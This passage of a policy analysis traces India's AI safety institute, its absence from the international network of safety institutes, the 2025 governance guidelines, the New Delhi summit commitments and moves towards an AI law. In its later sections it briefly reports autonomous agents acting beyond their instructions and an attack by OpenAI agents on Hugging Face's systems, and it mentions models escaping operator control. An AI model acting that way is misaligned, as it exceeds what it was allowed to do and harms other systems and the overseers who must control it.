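Even so, the summits very probably influenced India's decision to found the institute, by showing Indian officials that other governments had such bodies and were starting to work through them. Singh attended the Seoul meeting, chaired the October consultation and was present at the January announcement. In October he wanted to know, among other things, how an Indian institute could work with those abroad. Commentators who wanted an institute, first Mohanty and Bharadwaj and later Sahiba, cited the statement in support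 of the idea. But there is no good evidence that India founded the institute in order to carry out the statement.

### A network without India

The international network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Statement of Intent, the leaders' annex at Seoul, which India had not joined. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the network arguably the main concrete effort at international coordination in the field. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, six weeks after MeitY's consultation. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

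The AI safety institute network's founding membership does not suggest that India was absent because it had missed the leaders' session. Kenya, like India, had adopted only the ministers' text and had not joined the Statement of Intent, yet it became a founding member. Germany and Italy had joined the Statement of Intent but were not among the ten founding members, although CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that they were once potential members.

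A better explanation is that India had no suitable body to send. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety and evaluation. India had neither in November 2024, though MeitY could presumably have given an existing office the task. Whether anyone invited India is unknown.

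India missed a joint test that would have suited it. Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, covering its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text, and its abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, according to a 2024 fact sheet on the network's launch from NIST, the American standards agency. The ministers had planned this kind of cooperation across languages in paragraph 1.6, and few countries have more to gain from it than India, which has 22 officially recognised languages.

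The announcement of an Indian institute did not change the network's membership. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AI Security Institute listed the same ten members in July 2026, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. By then India had had an institute, at least in name, for almost 18 months, so the lack of one can no longer fully explain India's absence. The network had arranged to meet at India's AI summit in early 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

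India took part in the scientific review that the ministers had resolved to support in W2. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared on 29 January 2025, the day before Vaishnaw's announcement. India's nominee on its advisory panel was Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. He had also served on the panel for the interim version, which came out before the Seoul summit, so India was continuing work it had begun after Bletchley. The report lists 19 civil society groups and 14 companies as reviewers, none of them Indian.

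### Paris and the missing thresholds

Modi and President Emmanuel Macron of France co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India was to host the next summit. Nine months earlier, in Seoul, India had sent a civil servant to the ministers' meeting and had no seat among the leaders.

The Paris summit was also the deadline in W3 for threshold proposals, and the governments presented none. The summit's closing statement, which India and China signed and the US and the UK did not, commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. Its main subjects are access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest. It contains no thresholds or proposals for them, and it sets no new deadline.

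The closest governments had come to agreeing on thresholds was the network's joint statement on risk assessment of November 2024. The members agreed, as NIST summarises it, that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria describe how to do an assessment well, but they do not set thresholds. If a careful, reproducible test showed that a model doubles the share of novices who complete one step in making a toxin, the criteria would help establish that the result is sound, but someone would still have to decide whether that increase is severe.

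By February 2025, some AI companies had published their own thresholds, as they had promised in Seoul, but these differed from one another and governments had not agreed to them. The International AI Safety Report did not propose common thresholds, since it reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

India shares this failure with the other 26 countries and the European Union. None of them broke a promise, because they had stated only an "ambition". But India co-chaired the meeting for which the proposals were meant, so it was better placed than most to raise the matter. There is no public sign that it did so or that it had drafted a proposal of its own.

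## What India did next: March 2025 to December 2026

In 2026, Indian officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, was running. MeitY told members of parliament that it had launched the institute, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that went to parliament on 30 March. The same month, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described the institute as already working through a hub-and-spoke network. But on 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said the institute's "formal constitution" was still to come, according to Business Standard's paraphrase in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

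### What exists of the institute

The accounts are compatible if "launched" means that the government announced the institute and began funding projects in its name. Indian ministries usually "constitute" a body by issuing an order that sets out its members and duties, and Shrivastava's remark suggests that this had not happened 20 months after the announcement. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a February summary from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists the institute among the bodies India should establish, but later recommends giving it adequate resources, as though it already existed. The title of a 1 October opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), suggests that India had no such institute at all.

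The Mission was supporting 13 of these projects by July 2026, up from the original eight, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), a column for the privacy association IAPP. They cover bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. When the parliamentary committee asked about progress on some of the first eight, MeitY reported a result from only one. A team at IIT Roorkee had an initial method for balancing training data across sensitive attributes. For instance, if a set of past loan decisions shows few women being approved, such a method adjusts the data so that a model trained on it is less likely to learn to reject women.

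MeitY also told the committee that the five-year budget for the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar was ₹20.46 crore, the same as in February 2025. Split evenly among 13 projects, that would be about ₹1.6 crore (roughly US$190,000) each, leaving nothing for a central staff.

It is unclear which institutions joined after IndiaAI called for partners in May 2025, or whether the institute has its own director or employees. None of these official descriptions mentions a published test or an evaluation of a frontier model. The institute may have done work it did not publicise, but the government had every reason to publicise such an evaluation if there was one.

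### The guidelines of November 2025

While the institute waited, MeitY settled the general policy by releasing the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). A committee that the ministry had appointed in July wrote the guidelines around seven principles, or "sutras". In PIB's summary, these are trust; putting people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that people can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

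"Innovation over restraint" has the most effect on how the other principles apply. The committee wanted responsible innovation to take priority over caution, other things being equal, so a regulator who is unsure whether a product is dangerous would lean towards allowing it.

The committee reviewed existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights, crime and other subjects, and concluded that these laws already covered many of the risks. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a deepfake. The committee did not ask for a general AI law, preferring to amend particular laws where there were gaps, such as who is liable when several companies have contributed to a system. On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha that it did not need a single law across all sectors at that stage.

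The committee did not oppose new laws in principle. Its long-term plan included them for "emerging risks and capabilities", and it accepted that increasingly autonomous systems would be hard for the existing rules to keep up with. It also conceded that voluntary frameworks lack legal force, which is the main objection to relying on them.

The committee's list of risks, as summarized by PIB, includes loss of control over AI systems, one of the two severe risks in the Seoul statement. The other, chemical and biological weapons, is missing, though the list does cover threats to national security. The committee recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. It also wanted an India-specific way of classifying risks, based on evidence of real-world harm, and a national database of AI incidents. Both would be useful for bias and deepfakes, which have already hurt people,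 but much less useful for dangers like AI-assisted biological weapons, which require action before there are any incidents to record.

The committee proposed that the safety institute do research, draft standards, develop testing methods and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), work with foreign bodies, and give technical advice to regulators and industry. Most safety institutes have a similar role. The committee did not propose that the institute license models.

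Two further bodies were to steer policy: an AI Governance Group and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. The government set up the first in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group. The National e-Governance Division's notice *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* calls it India's "central institutional mechanism" for developing and coordinating AI governance policy. The group brings together ministries and deals with sectoral regulators, coordinating their work rather than supervising companies. The word "economic" was not in the name originally proposed, and its addition fits a policy that treats AI first as a source of growth.

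### What the New Delhi summit added

India hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series, the India AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its theme was "AI for All", and "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of its seven working themes. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) contrasts the summit's emphasis on farming, health care, education and public services with the attention some advanced economies give to frontier models.

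The summit's most specific text on testing was a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact commitments, which the parliamentary committee reproduces. There are two:

- Companies will publish statistics on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised data, before the next summit.
- Companies will test their models in a selection of languages and cultural settings, and work with local partners on tests for under-represented languages.

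The second takes up language and culture from paragraph 1.6 of the Seoul statement but shifts the emphasis from safety to quality. The companies promise to evaluate "multilingual capabilities" and hope to improve the experience of users around the world. A company could meet this promise by testing whether a model explains a government benefit correctly in Marathi, without checking whether it refuses dangerous requests in that language. Companies also choose the languages, tools and models themselves and report on progress only "to the extent practicable and appropriate".

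Neither commitment contains a risk threshold. According to ISAS's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the governments' own declaration encouraged firms to be transparent, invest in safety research and take part in multilingual evaluations. These requests are reasonable, but they do not define the thresholds planned in Seoul.

### The turn towards a law

On 11 June 2026, four months after the summit, Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law specifically for AI, because the Information Technology Act dated from 2000 and the world had changed. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* for July 2026 points out that this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position on legislation.

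Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, then said on 3 July that existing rules had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but that "the time is getting right" for AI regulation. DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing, says Krishnan* quotes the remark, and Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026) gives the date. On 9 July, Krishnan announced that the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

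The central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, acted sooner. In early June it gave banks and other firms it regulates until 30 June to assess gaps in their defences against cyberattacks that use frontier AI, and required their boards to approve the assessments. A deputy governor said regulators were discussing "Mythos-class" models, meaning systems comparable to Mythos, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. Later that month the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on managing the risks of models that banks use, including those they buy from others.

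This is the clearest Indian example of a regulator making firms prepare for the risks of frontier AI, wherever the model comes from. The regulator had long-standing powers over banks, and the safety institute made no obvious contribution. The risk it addressed was cyberattacks, which were not among the two severe risks named in Seoul.

By the autumn the ministry was also worried about autonomous AI agents. When asked about agents that had acted beyond their instructions, officials said that companies already had to report such cases as cyber incidents, and that the ministry was tightening the rules on when companies must report and what the reports must contain (Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026)). At the October event Shrivastava cited Mythos and an attack by OpenAI agents on the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons AI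 needed proper regulation. He also objected to leaving the rules to the United States and China, whose presidents had just agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents.

The next day, 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for AI regulations. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that it was to cover safety and security, retraining workers and limiting harm. Vaishnaw said that industry would have to do most of the regulating. He also announced a stricter rule for government AI projects, which only companies on an approved list could bid for.

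It is unclear how far the paper had progressed by then. Vaishnaw said he would "request the department to come out with" it, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). That sounds as if the ministry had not started, although Krishnan had announced in July that drafting would begin.

On 23 October Vaishnaw repeated that AI's risks now justified a law, but the paper was due only in "the coming weeks". Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam newspaper, also reported that consultations would start within weeks. At the same event Vaishnaw urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI. He presumably counted India among them, since MeitY often cites a Stanford index that ranks it fourth. His proposal resembles what 27 countries and the European Union had already planned in Seoul, but it would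 include far fewer countries.

The 30 days ended on 7 November. The paper had still not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published that day. The explanation is believable, given how much the models had changed that autumn, but they will keep changing, and MeitY will not publish anything if it waits for them to settle. As of 6 December, India had neither a general AI law nor a public draft of one.

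### Chips, fellowships and laboratories

India's record on access to AI is much easier to measure. The table compares early figures, mostly from MeitY's account of the Mission's first year, with the latest ones.

| Measure | Early figure | Figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI) | 10,000 targeted in 2024; 18,693 in January 2025 | Over 38,000 in February and October |
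| Datasets on AIKosh, the government's sharing platform | Over 1,000 | Over 9,500 in February |
| Student fellowships | Over 200 | 686 in July |
| Data and AI laboratories | 27 being set up | 27 open and 188 in progress in July |

The Mission reached almost four times its original target for chips, and PIB gives a new target of 100,000. Private companies supply the chips, and the government does not buy most of them. Bidding fixed the price at nearly ₹115 per GPU-hour, and the Mission subsidises the users. A startup can therefore rent a few dozen chips for a week instead of buying them.

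Reported growth then slowed. In October, officials were still citing "more than 38,000", the same number PIB had given eight months earlier. By then the government had invited bids for 10,000 more, 3,000 of them for its own use.

The number of chips is also a poor guide to how much researchers use them. By July 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, an amount that 38,000 chips running day and night would supply in about ten days. The total may leave out large users, such as companies training Indian language models, so it does not prove that the chips are idle. But it suggests that hours used would be a better measure of access than chips available.

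The skills figures also need care because some official totals mix plans with results. PIB describes the government's programmes as "supporting" 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. These look like targets, since India had awarded only 686 fellowships five months later, about 5% of the total. PIB also describes a network of 570 data laboratories, which equals the 27 that were open plus the 543 that the government had approved for colleges and training institutes, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. Online training has reached far more people, with over 168,000 taking AI courses on one government-backed platform, though a short course is hardly comparable to a funded doctorate.

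### The critics and the ministry

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which runs the Mission's machine-unlearning project, complained in October that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". This may be too harsh if academic datasets for measuring bias count, but the lack of benchmarks is a practical weakness. Without its own, India depends on tests that foreigners wrote, mostly for their own languages and problems, and has little to offer when other countries' institutes exchange theirs. Money for chips does not solve this, because someone still has to decide what a dangerous answer looks like in Bengali or Telugu, write the questions and check that the scores are meaningful.

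On 29 September, American AI companies signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls and outside audits. In response, Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the technology industry association Nasscom, criticised the reliance on voluntary measures, calling them "necessary but woefully insufficient". In Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026), he argued that strong, technically competent regulators had made medicines and aviation safer without stopping innovation, and that India needed binding rules on matters such as transparency. His view carries some weight because Nasscom's members would have to obey those rules. He also worried that India might lose access to frontier models.

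MeitY officials replied in September that India had no reason to pause its research, because "we are not at the frontier end of it" and the country mainly wanted applications and models that work for its people. This is a sound answer to calls for a pause, since a team adapting a small model to advise farmers on pests adds almost nothing to the risks that worry people about frontier systems. But it does not address Velamakanni's point, because Indians use frontier models built in other countries, and an application that runs on one of them inherits many of its faults.

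The other part is Vaishnaw's "techno-legal" approach. He argues that a law alone cannot regulate AI and that regulation must rely heavily on technical tools. He is right that a ban on malicious deepfakes achieves little if nobody can detect them, and several of the Mission's projects are meant to supply such tools. But the tools work only if companies adopt them. A law adds little if most companies would do so anyway, but if the careless ones would not, the government needs a way to make them, which is Velamakanni's point.

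The parliamentary committee asked MeitY whether India should restrict foreign models such as ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. The ministry preferred safeguards to restrictions. It cited the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which protects people's data on AI platforms from any country but does not take full effect until 13 May 2027. It also cited technical guidelines from CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, on documenting a system's design, training data and known vulnerabilities. This documentation could help a buyer find security holes. Neither the act nor the guidelines require anyone to test whether a model can help make a weapon or escape its operators' control.
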